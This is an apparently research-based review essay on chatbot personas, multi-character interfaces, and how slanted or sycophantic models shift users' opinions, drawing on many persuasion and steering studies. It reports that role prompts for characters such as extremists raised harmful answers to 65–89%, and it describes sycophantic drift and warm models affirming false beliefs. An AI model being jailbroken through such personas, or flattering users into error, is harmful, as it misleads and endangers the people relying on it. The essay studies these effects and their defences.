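Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, argue in detail for showing users several characters at once. They build on *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?*, which links the spread of chatbots to a loss of skills and more uniform knowledge. They argue that three kinds of problem arise when a chatbot gives an apparently complete answer in one authoritative voice.

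The first view is that people let the chatbot think for them. Most people save mental effort where they can, and a polished answer leaves little obvious work to do, so they do not compare perspectives, weigh drawbacks or look for what is missing. A friendly, confident tone encourages them to accept the answer as it is. Ghosh and colleagues argue that if this happens often enough, people lose the ability to think a question through while becoming more confident that they can. Someone who catches a chatbot's mistakes in their own field may still trust it in fields where they could not spot them.

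People's political beliefs may also narrow. Most large models lean slightly left on average, and a model can pass on a lean just by choosing which facts to mention. Models are also often sycophantic. Ghosh and colleagues count both tendencies as narrowing, and in both cases the user never hears from a serious opponent. But the effects on a population should be quite different. A shared lean would draw everyone towards the same opinions, whereas sycophancy would make conservatives more conservative and progressives more progressive.

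The remaining harm is a loss of diversity. Companies train models largely on Western, English-language text and then adjust them to suit the preferences of a fairly narrow group of human raters. Sorensen and colleagues, whom the review cites, found about 50% less entropy (a measure of how varied the answers are) in models after this adjustment. Users may then pick up the same few ideas. When Anderson and colleagues had people brainstorm with ChatGPT, each person's ideas were as varied as those of people using another tool, but different people's ideas were more alike, which none of them would have noticed from their own list.

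In an earlier draft of *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, the researchers traced all three harms to one design choice. In the October 2026 version, they acknowledge that unbalanced training data also reduces diversity, and call the single voice the "enabling condition" that lets the harms reach users. From this they infer that one fairly easy change to the interface could reduce all three harms.

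Their mock-up shows a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answering side by side. If a user brought up the downtown charge, the Skeptic might doubt that traffic would fall, the Optimist might describe quieter streets, and the Philosopher might ask whether poor drivers should pay as much as rich ones. None of them gives the user a verdict, so she has to compare the answers and do some of the thinking herself. She can see from their disagreement that the question is contested. A minority view that a single answer would have obscured can have its own character.

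Part of the reasoning comes from multiplayer games. In a group battle, one player absorbs the damage while another heals the group, so each sees only part of the situation and has good reason to speak up. The roles are fictional and temporary, which makes it easier to disagree. But players combine their partial views as a group, while the user of a multi-character interface has to combine the characters' views alone.

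*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* is a narrative review, so its authors selected and interpreted existing studies. It proposes a programme of research but does not test the remedy. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for direct comparisons with single-character chatbots. Two of them have a stake in the result because they founded the Pluralistic AI Lab, which builds multi-character prototypes.

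Some of the studies they cite also fit a different explanation. Several tested single-voice chatbots that ask probing questions instead of supplying answers, and these seemed to improve students' thinking (though in one study the students were simulated). If such chatbots work, the problem may be that other chatbots give users finished answers, and one good questioner could help users as much as four characters.

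A more serious difficulty comes from another cited study, in which Shi and Haupt had models take on the positions of 277 professional philosophers. The simulated philosophers agreed on questions where the real ones disagree. A model that cannot keep philosophers' views distinct may also give a Skeptic and an Optimist mostly the same opinions. Ghosh and colleagues suggest building such interfaces on models designed to express a wider range of values, but this would make the remedy considerably more expensive.

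### Objections from each side

People who think characters matter can object that users judge a claim partly by who makes it, because few can check for themselves whether, for example, a charge reduced traffic in another city. A character also affects whether users stay long enough to hear an argument, since they may close the app if Ray is rude.

With multi-character interfaces, they worry instead that users will not treat the characters evenly. A Republican may read Ray's answer and skip the rest. Several characters who agree with each other could also have more influence than their arguments deserve. Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, played 40 students five positive reviews of each of three books. Half the students heard five synthetic voices, and half heard one voice read all the reviews. The words were identical, but students who heard five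 voices thought better of the books and expected the public to like them more. The result held in a second experiment, in which the researchers made clear that the voices were artificial.

By the same logic, three characters in favour of the downtown charge and one against could look like a majority, even though a single model wrote them all. Earlier research that Lee and Nass cite suggests that additional sources are more persuasive only if each offers a different, convincing argument and seems independent of the others. Users who remember that one model plays every part might therefore discount the apparent majority. Lee and Nass's second experiment does not show whether they would, because a listener could know that the voices were synthetic and still believe that five different customers had written the reviews. Ghosh and colleagues accept the general danger and warn that a biased set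 of characters could narrow opinion more than a single one does.

Someone who thinks that the arguments, not the characters, affect how users reason would ask why the extra characters are necessary. The default assistant can give the best case for and against the charge in one reply, which takes less time to read than four. A fair test of a multi-character interface would compare it with a single assistant that gives the same arguments, to see whether users do any better with the characters.

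Advocates of several characters can reply that both rival views focus too narrowly, mostly on which way a conversation moves someone's opinion. A chatbot could persuade everyone with sound arguments and still leave them less able to construct one. If good arguments persuade people, then whoever selects the arguments has a great deal of power, and a user who hears only one well-informed voice has no easy way to tell what it left out. She may not even look for omissions. Lu and colleagues, cited in the review, found that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

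### Five points of disagreement

The three views differ on five questions. On some, the expected answers are similar, and the disagreement is about why the answer matters.

| Question | If characters shape thinking | If arguments do the work | If the single voice is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a character change the model's answers? | It need not, since the same answer can have a different effect from a different speaker | If so, this is the main way a character could matter | It must, or several characters will give one opinion in several voices |
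| Does a chatbot's slant move opinion? | Yes, and more so when users trust the character | Yes, through the arguments it includes and leaves out | Yes, and users miss it because they hear nobody else |
| Does identity or manner add anything to the arguments? | Yes, through credibility, similarity and warmth | Very little, except when people are not thinking hard | Perhaps, but the main benefit is in contrasting viewpoints |
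| Do trust and confidence shift? | Yes, and opinions tend to follow | Possibly, without much change in opinions | Yes, a single polished voice makes both too high |
| Do several characters help? | Only if users don't just follow the one they like | No more than one reply that covers the same arguments | Yes, if the characters really disagree |

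## Whether a character changes what the model says

Under all three views, a character may change the model's answers, and the case for showing several characters depends on this. A short prompt can move the answers far to the left or right politically and change which facts they include. The prompt does not add to the model's knowledge, and the character may not keep its position once a user argues back.

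### From a prompt to a speaker

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on all the text so far, and the software picks one and adds it. The system prompt sits at the start of that text, so it affects the probabilities at every step. Suppose the prompt describes Ray, a blunt bus driver who opposes the downtown charge, and the user asks whether the charge is fair. In the model's training text, what people say mostly fits how the surrounding text describes them, so the most probable reply is the sort of thing Ray would say.

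Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea into a general account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They call the model and the software around it a simulator, and the characters it can produce "simulacra". A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but they think it a mistake to attribute these to the chatbot itself. They also argue that there is no real speaker behind the character who privately disagrees with it: "it is role-play all the way down". According to *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024), a role prompt makes the model favour some of the simulacra it has already learned, which differ in how they think and write as well as in their life stories. Ray's prompt therefore selects among speakers the model could already imitate, without adding any knowledge about buses.

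After the first round of training, a model can continue a text as almost any character. Developers then train it further, on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its replies, until it reliably responds as a helpful AI assistant. The model has therefore had far more training in playing this default assistant than in playing any other character, and a prompt like Ray's has to shift the model away from that default.

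In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this pull in three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When assigned roles such as lawyer or debugger, the models typically accepted the job but still described themselves as AI. Ray might likewise describe himself as an AI while giving a bus driver's opinions. Other roles had a much stronger effect. When the prompt described someone likely to go along with a harmful request, such as an extremist who favours violence, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when no character was assigned.

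### Characters as directions inside the model

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Many character traits correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, which researchers call a persona vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. Researchers start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and have the model produce some replies that show it and some that do not. They average the activations for each group and subtract:

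v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Adding αv to h, the activations at some point in a reply, strengthens the trait when α is positive and weakens it when α is negative. Researchers can also measure how far h lies along v, without changing the reply, to check whether the trait is starting to appear.

Lu and colleagues did much the same for whole characters. They took 275 roles, ranging from editors to ghosts, and collected 1,200 replies for each by combining five prompts with 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model played the role, then looked for the main way these averages differed. In all three models, the main difference ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was close to the sober end. The researchers called the direction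 from the average role to the default assistant the "Assistant Axis".

To check that the axis has an effect, the researchers pushed the models along it. One model, prompted to be an economist, at first answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. After a push away from the assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. The researchers also pushed towards the assistant in models that had been through only the first round of training, and these models more often described their job as therapist or consultant. Developers thus seem to have built the assistant largely out of helpful human types already in the training text, which is another reason not to treat it as neutral.

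Political identity seems to have a direction as well. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) recorded the activations of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a single direction would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. Amplifying or removing that direction while the model was replying changed what it wrote. Calling Ray a Republican in his prompt may work partly through a similar direction, but this is an inference, because Tam altered the activations directly.

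### Political positions and the choice of evidence

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) is the largest study of political steering. Seven open-weight models answered the 62-item Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people. The test places answers on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. Larger models gave answers that varied more between characters and were more polarized, presumably because they are better at imitation. People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so these results may not apply to ordinary conversations.

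Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, used a more natural task. They wrote 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning view, and asked models to comment in up to 200 words. Five of the models commented as each of three characters, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Three other models scored every comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The assigned character explained about 25% of the variation in scores for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21% for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and 11% for o4-mini and Mistral Small. Differences between the news items mattered more, explaining most of the remaining variation.

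Characters can also affect which facts a reader sees. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarized Swiss court decisions while playing someone with a stake in them. The summaries tended to favour the facts and legal reasoning that suited the role, even when the prompt also asked for balance. This is probably harder for a user to deal with than an open opinion. A user can discount Ray's stated view of the downtown charge, but someone who asks him to summarize a traffic study can't see what he left out.

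In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), giving models partisan characters made their endorsements of political messages more polarized. Models given the left-leaning character were also less willing to endorse messages that used persuasion techniques than messages that used none, while those given the right-leaning character made almost no such distinction.

An overall accuracy score can miss this kind of slant. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models decide whether posts and memes were hateful. They used the characters that had given the most extreme answers to the Political Compass Test. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B on a set of 10,000 posts:

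| Characters | Posts flagged as hateful | Hateful posts caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 31.5% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| Libertarian left | 36.7% | 83.5% | 77.9% |

The left-libertarian characters caught more hateful posts but also flagged more posts that weren't hateful, so the two groups were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Civelli and colleagues then tested the characters on 688 hateful posts that attacked political groups and found that they tended to defend their own side.

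Motivated reasoning means handling information so as to reach a conclusion one already favours. Models without an assigned character do not seem to do this generally. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning on ten models without assigned characters. The original studies had changed people's opinions by, for example, telling them which party backed an energy law and that they would later have to justify their party loyalty. None of the models closely matched the human pattern, although many refused to answer so often that the researchers had to leave them out of some comparisons. Pate and colleagues cite studies by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues in which models given a political affiliation or an occupation did behave somewhat like motivated reasoners. The character is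 therefore the more likely source of the bias, but the studies used different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly.

A label can affect reasoning on questions it has nothing to do with. The best-known demonstration is *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), in which models answered reasoning questions as people of various identities. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one, and the bias appeared in 96% of the sets of questions. That model is long out of date, and the effect may be much smaller in current ones. But if some of it remains, Ray could argue worse than a professor with the same opinion only because the model associates bus drivers with weaker arguments. An experiment that changed only his job title would then also change the quality of the arguments users read.

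### Expertise and warmth

Telling a model that it is an expert does not reliably make it more accurate. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy, and which role happened to help was largely random.

A more recent test found that expert roles can reduce accuracy. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 71.6% with no character to 68.0% with a very short description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, they asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a character, it correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. When assigned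 the role of a maths expert, it wrongly counted nine rolls that total less than 3.

The expert descriptions did help with writing, tone and the layout of answers, and a "safety monitor" character refused more harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that a character shifts the model towards following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it directly. By contrast, models trained to reason at length improved on reasoning, coding and science with almost any character, relevant or not, so the extra text probably helped more than the expertise. Hu and colleagues used fairly small models, and a stronger one would not fail the dice question. Still, there is little reason to think that renaming Ray "Dr Ray, transport economist" would make his claims about traffic more accurate, although it might well make people trust them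 more.

Making a model warmer can affect its accuracy as well as its manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

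The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test, and training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had lost little of their knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the models to give cold, concise replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the added errors.

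Ibrahim and colleagues think the models learned to combine warmth with agreement from human writing, where the two tend to go together because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. If that is right, a developer who makes a character warmer will also tend to make it more agreeable, and its stance will depend more on the user's.

Most of this evidence comes from training, whereas most assigned characters come from a prompt. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) also tested a warm system prompt on two models. The prompt generally added fewer errors than training did, and less consistently, but the increases still reached 14 and 12 points when users stated false beliefs. A prompt that makes Ray gentler could therefore make him less likely to tell a user that she is wrong about the bus timetable.

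### Whether the character keeps its position

The studies described so far mostly looked at single replies, but a chatbot has to keep up its character for a whole conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured changes on both sides of a debate. They recruited 266 American adults and gave each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. For one of these groups, the prompt also included personal details, such as the participant's age, job and reasons for their opinion.

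People's ratings changed by 0.75 points on a five-point scale after reading the statement, 0.87 after the standard chat and 0.93 after the personalized one. Neither chat differed significantly from reading. Jiang and colleagues conclude that human opinions barely moved, but their measure counts change in either direction, so it doesn't distinguish people who were persuaded from those whose original view hardened. The comparison group had also just read the opposing case. The study therefore shows only that debating had no detectable advantage over reading. The 95% interval for the difference between the standard chat and reading runs from about −0.22 to 0.46 points, so a moderate advantage is still possible.

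The model changed its position more than the participants did. When the researchers gave it the finished conversation and asked for its own rating, that rating had shifted by about 1.20 points in the standard chats and 1.46 in the personalized ones. The model usually ended up closer to neutral, not on the user's side. In 89 of the 166 debates, the gap between the model and the participant narrowed mainly because the model moved, and in 36 mainly because the participant did. Participants noticed the gap narrowing but underestimated by how much.

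Part of the shift may come from the way Jiang and colleagues measured it. They checked that the model began on its assigned side, but treated its starting rating as fixed. That rating must have been close to the end of the scale, because the average gap began at about 3.5 points out of a possible 4, so almost any change in the rating would count as movement towards the user. The effect of personalization is also less certain than the two averages suggest. By a rough calculation from the spread of the results, the difference between the chats could be between −0.05 and 0.62 points.

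The transcripts provide better evidence that users caused at least some of the change. One participant described how compulsory service had led to a love of volunteering, and the model, which was supposed to be arguing against compulsory service, praised the story and softened its position. The model shifted its position after 41% of users' logical arguments and 40% of their emotional appeals. A debater who responded mainly to reasons would presumably shift more often after the logical arguments. But another model sorted the messages into these types with only 73% accuracy, and its errors could hide a real difference.

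A character should sometimes yield, since one that never concedes a good point is little help to someone trying to think. But if Ray is meant to argue against the downtown charge, he fails when he gradually comes to agree with a user who supports it. She may find his agreement more reassuring than the default assistant's, because she thinks she has won over an opponent. This drift also makes experiments harder to interpret. If Ray argues firmly in his first reply and weakly in his fifth, a small effect on users may mean only that they spent little time with the character the researchers had designed.

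A stronger political identity does not seem to solve the problem. Fu and colleagues also varied what the model knew about the user, and found that the model's own character explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's identity or opinion moved the model. Suppose the default assistant scores 0 on their scale and Ray scores +6, and a progressive user's message moves each three points left. The assistant ends at −3 and Ray at +3. Ray is still on the right, but he has moved as far as the assistant. The study measured single replies, so a long argument might move him further.

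The user's opinion also affected which evidence the replies included. Across the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested without a character, the share of replies that left out one side's facts or arguments rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion. Stored information about the user also affects newer models' answers. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models that cite sources. When a model's memory identified the user as a Republican, the first three sources it cited shifted to the right, about as much as if one left-leaning source had been replaced with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. Among individual models, the shift was statistically significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

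The default assistant can also drift. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The assistant stayed close to its usual character in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users talked through emotional troubles or pressed it about its own nature. Its position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on its previous position.

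Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for how far the activations must lie along the Assistant Axis and raises any that fall below it. In two models, it cut harmful answers to prompts with dangerous characters by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ordinary tests. It would not help Ray, because it keeps the model close to the default assistant, and Ray has to differ from that character. Developers could try a similar limit along a direction for Ray's own stance, or repeat his instructions before every reply. Repeating them might work if the most recent text influences the model most, but none of these studies tried it.

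## Whether a chatbot's slant moves opinion

An assigned character can slant a chatbot's answers and change which facts they include, but this matters to users only if slanted answers change what they think. Several experiments have tested this by giving a chatbot a side and measuring people's opinions before and after they talk with it. Opinions move, often by several points out of 100, and they can move even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade.

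### Chatbots with a hidden party

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5-turbo. Their software added an instruction before each participant's message. For the conservative version, the instruction began "Respond as a radical right US Republican" and then gave the chatbot's stance on the topic. It also told the model to avoid the words "Republican" and "conservative" and not to speak in the first person. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased.

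In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics. One was a topic conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. The other was a topic liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. Most people treated the chatbot as a search engine and began by asking what the topic was.

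On the conservative topics, the odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high for Democrats who used the conservative chatbot as for Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger shift to the left. On the liberal topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support in both parties, but the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect. The neutral chatbot had already moved both parties to the left, leaving little room for the liberal one to move them further.

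In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among four services. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then made a final decision. Between the proposal and the final decision, Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. Most of the shifts differed significantly from those in the neutral group, but a few did not, including the Democrats' increase for public safety. People are probably more willing to change an imaginary budget than a real one. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the split.

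About 54% of those who used a slanted chatbot later said it was biased. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that about 15% of those who used the neutral one said the same, so people could partly tell the difference. The opinions of those who noticed the bias shifted about as much as the opinions of those who missed it, so noticing did not seem to protect them. However, Fisher and colleagues could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, and the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

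### Defence spending and the question of backlash

People may be easy to sway on the Lacey Act because they have no opinion of it. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested a more familiar issue, US defence spending. Its 336 participants rated their preferred level of spending from 1 to 8 before and after sending a chatbot at least six messages. The researchers instructed one chatbot to persuade participants to favour a smaller military budget, another to persuade them to favour a larger one, and a third to stay neutral.

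Average ratings fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one and rose by 0.18 with the one that argued for more spending. Only the pro-spending chatbot's result differed significantly from the neutral one's, although the researchers claim in their summary that both slanted chatbots shifted ratings significantly. The gap between the pro-cuts chatbot and the neutral one was 0.19 points, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so the pro-cuts chatbot may still have had a modest effect.

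Wise and colleagues present the experiment as a test of framing alone, in which each chatbot gave the same facts but appealed to people's values differently. Their prompts don't fit this description well, because both persuasive chatbots had to appeal to the same value, fiscal conservatism. These two chatbots differed in which side they argued for, and the neutral chatbot differed from both in not trying to persuade.

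The researchers also report a backfire effect, in which an opposing argument drives people further towards their original view. They count 32 of the 62 liberals who talked with the pro-spending chatbot, and 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked with the one that wanted cuts. The neutral chatbot provides the obvious check on these numbers:

| Participants | Chatbot | Wanted more spending afterwards | Wanted less | No change |
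|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 liberals | For more spending | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| 68 liberals | Neutral | 13% | 13% | 74% |
| 35 conservatives | For cuts | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| 35 conservatives | Neutral | 26% | 17% | 57% |

Thirty-two liberals did not change their rating. Only seven lowered theirs, about the same share as with the neutral chatbot, and far more moved towards the pro-spending chatbot's position than away from it. Twelve conservatives raised their ratings after hearing the case for cuts, but nine also raised theirs after talking with the neutral chatbot, and a difference of three people could easily be chance.

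The ratings therefore give little evidence of backlash, though some could have gone undetected. Many liberals started at the bottom of the scale and could not go lower. The researchers also excluded 178 of their 514 recruits, who had dropped out, lost their connection or sent too few messages, and some of them may have left in anger. The transcripts do contain anger. One liberal argued in capital letters for love over weapons, but later wrote that the choice "hasn't changed at all", which suggests resistance to the chatbot rather than backlash.

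### Facts, and plenty of them

The UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues, were large enough to test why chatbots persuade. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, to supply facts and evidence, or to use "deep canvassing", in which a persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judging.

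The instruction to supply facts moved opinions the most, by 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. With the facts instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the conversation to the user's details added only 0.4 points on average. If these results apply to Ray, traffic statistics would make him more persuasive than skill at getting people to talk about their views would.

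Extra training also made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a user's mind most, and had it pick from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A developer could therefore make one character more persuasive than another without changing its prompt.

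But many of the facts were wrong. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. On a contested question, someone who moves ten points after hearing 25 claims, several of them false, has responded to what looked like evidence but may understand the issue less well than before. *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary from the London School of Economics, where one of the lead researchers works, adds that long conversations full of evidence may be hard to bring about in real life.

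### Does the conversation itself help?

In the UK experiments, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. An earlier American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found no such advantage. GPT-4 argued against people's existing views in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 participants and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. The experiments compared a generic message, a message tailored to the person's background, a six-turn conversation that argued directly, and a six-turn "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change.

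Nearly all the approaches moved opinions, typically by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and its effect on immigration was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the interview to do best and the generic message to do worst. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about two points or more, so tailoring or conversation may have had a smaller advantage.

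This result does not support the elaboration likelihood model, the theory that people who think harder about good arguments change their minds more. But the experiments did not measure how hard people thought, and six compulsory turns in a paid survey may not prompt much thought. The result fits better with the idea that information persuades people. The motivational interviewer offered no new arguments and worked with whatever the participant brought up, while the other three approaches used much the same arguments as one another. The UK conversations could last up to ten turns, which left more time for new claims. This may explain why they were more persuasive than a single message, while the American conversations were not.

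Argyle and colleagues also asked participants whether people on the other side were reasonable and deserved respect. Moving closer to opponents on the issue did not generally make participants respect them more. The exceptions were the two conversations about teachers, in which the chatbot often argued for tolerance as part of its case.

### Why AI beats expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on the amount of information, a chatbot should out-persuade a human who knows the subject but types slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000,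 but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters' effect rose by one point, which could be chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

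The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. They also lowered users' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points out of 100 each. Ratings of how well users felt understood fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. The experiment cannot show that claims alone made the difference, because the limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together. But when the researchers considered words and claims together, claims were more closely linked to persuasion.

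Users also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with users' sense that the persuader had lied. Feeling well informed was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Newer models complicate this explanation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the UK experiments' instruction to use facts, testing it on seven models and 19,145 people. Overall, it did no better than telling the model to persuade. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive, but the differences were small enough to be chance. It clearly made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, reducing its effect from 17 percentage points to 13, and GPT-5's effect fell from 20 points to 11. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers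 were no more persuasive than others.

The two sets of results may be compatible. The debater experiments gave the facts instruction to every AI that tried to change opinions, so they could not show whether it helped. A model can also make dozens of checkable claims without naming a source or giving a figure. Perhaps newer models already make so many claims that an instruction to add evidence mostly makes their arguments duller. It is safer to conclude that people respond to a large amount of relevant argument than that they respond to statistics.

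Most of the effect also fades. In the UK experiments, about 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. When researchers in the debater experiments contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even 1.9 points would be a lot if one short conversation had that effect on millions of people, but a single talk with Ray would probably have little effect on a person's opinion a year later.

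### Opinions can shift without an instruction to persuade

Most of these chatbots were told to change people's minds, whereas a typical assigned character has only a point of view. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the typical character in *The AI's Poker Face*. They had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. They told one version of the model to hold that feminism has not gone far enough and another that it has gone too far, and gave a third no position. They did not tell any version to persuade. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their own views without talking to a chatbot.

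On a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"), the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points towards its position relative to the control group, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The version with no assigned position also moved people, by 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Fisher and colleagues also found a leftward drift with their neutral chatbot. Comparing a slanted chatbot with a "neutral" one can therefore understate or overstate the slanted one's effect, depending on which way the neutral one leans.

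The model also argued its two assigned positions quite differently. It brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. When users disagreed with it, the "not far enough" version responded to the reasons of 83% of them, while the "too far" version did so for only 24% and often changed the subject. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's training may have made one side harder for it to argue, or that good arguments for that side may be scarcer. If a product offers Ray and an equally opinionated cyclist, a user could mistake the model's poor performance as one of them for a weakness in that side's case.

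Sycophancy did not seem to explain the shifts. The researchers judged 87% to 98% of the conversations to be sycophantic, depending on the version. Users found these conversations more agreeable and more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more. This is weak evidence because there were few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with an effect of half a point in either direction, which is more than the whole shift from the version with no assigned position. The study also covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

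### Why the character cannot take the credit

A partisan chatbot differs from a neutral one in what it claims and omits as well as in its character, so these experiments cannot show which difference moved people. Fisher and colleagues, for example, gave their partisan chatbots both a role and a stance. They instructed the conservative one to be a "radical right US Republican" and also to support or oppose the topic, or to want more money for public safety and veterans. Instructing it to take that side without mentioning a party might have worked just as well. In the budget conversations, the researchers found no significant difference in the persuasive techniques the three versions used, but the versions raised different considerations. For example, the conservative one talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

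Users also never learned which party the chatbot had been assigned, so they could not trust it as a fellow Republican or discount it as an opponent. The role could affect them only through what the model wrote. The defence-spending chatbots had no party or life story either, and the chatbots in the UK experiments were mostly told what to argue and how, rather than given identities. Slanted content can therefore shift people's opinions without any visible character, which supports the view that arguments account for most of the effect.

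A visible character might still add something, since these experiments arguably gave users barely any character to respond to. Only experiments that keep the arguments the same, or vary identity and manner separately, can measure what a character would add.

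## Whether a character's identity or manner adds to its arguments

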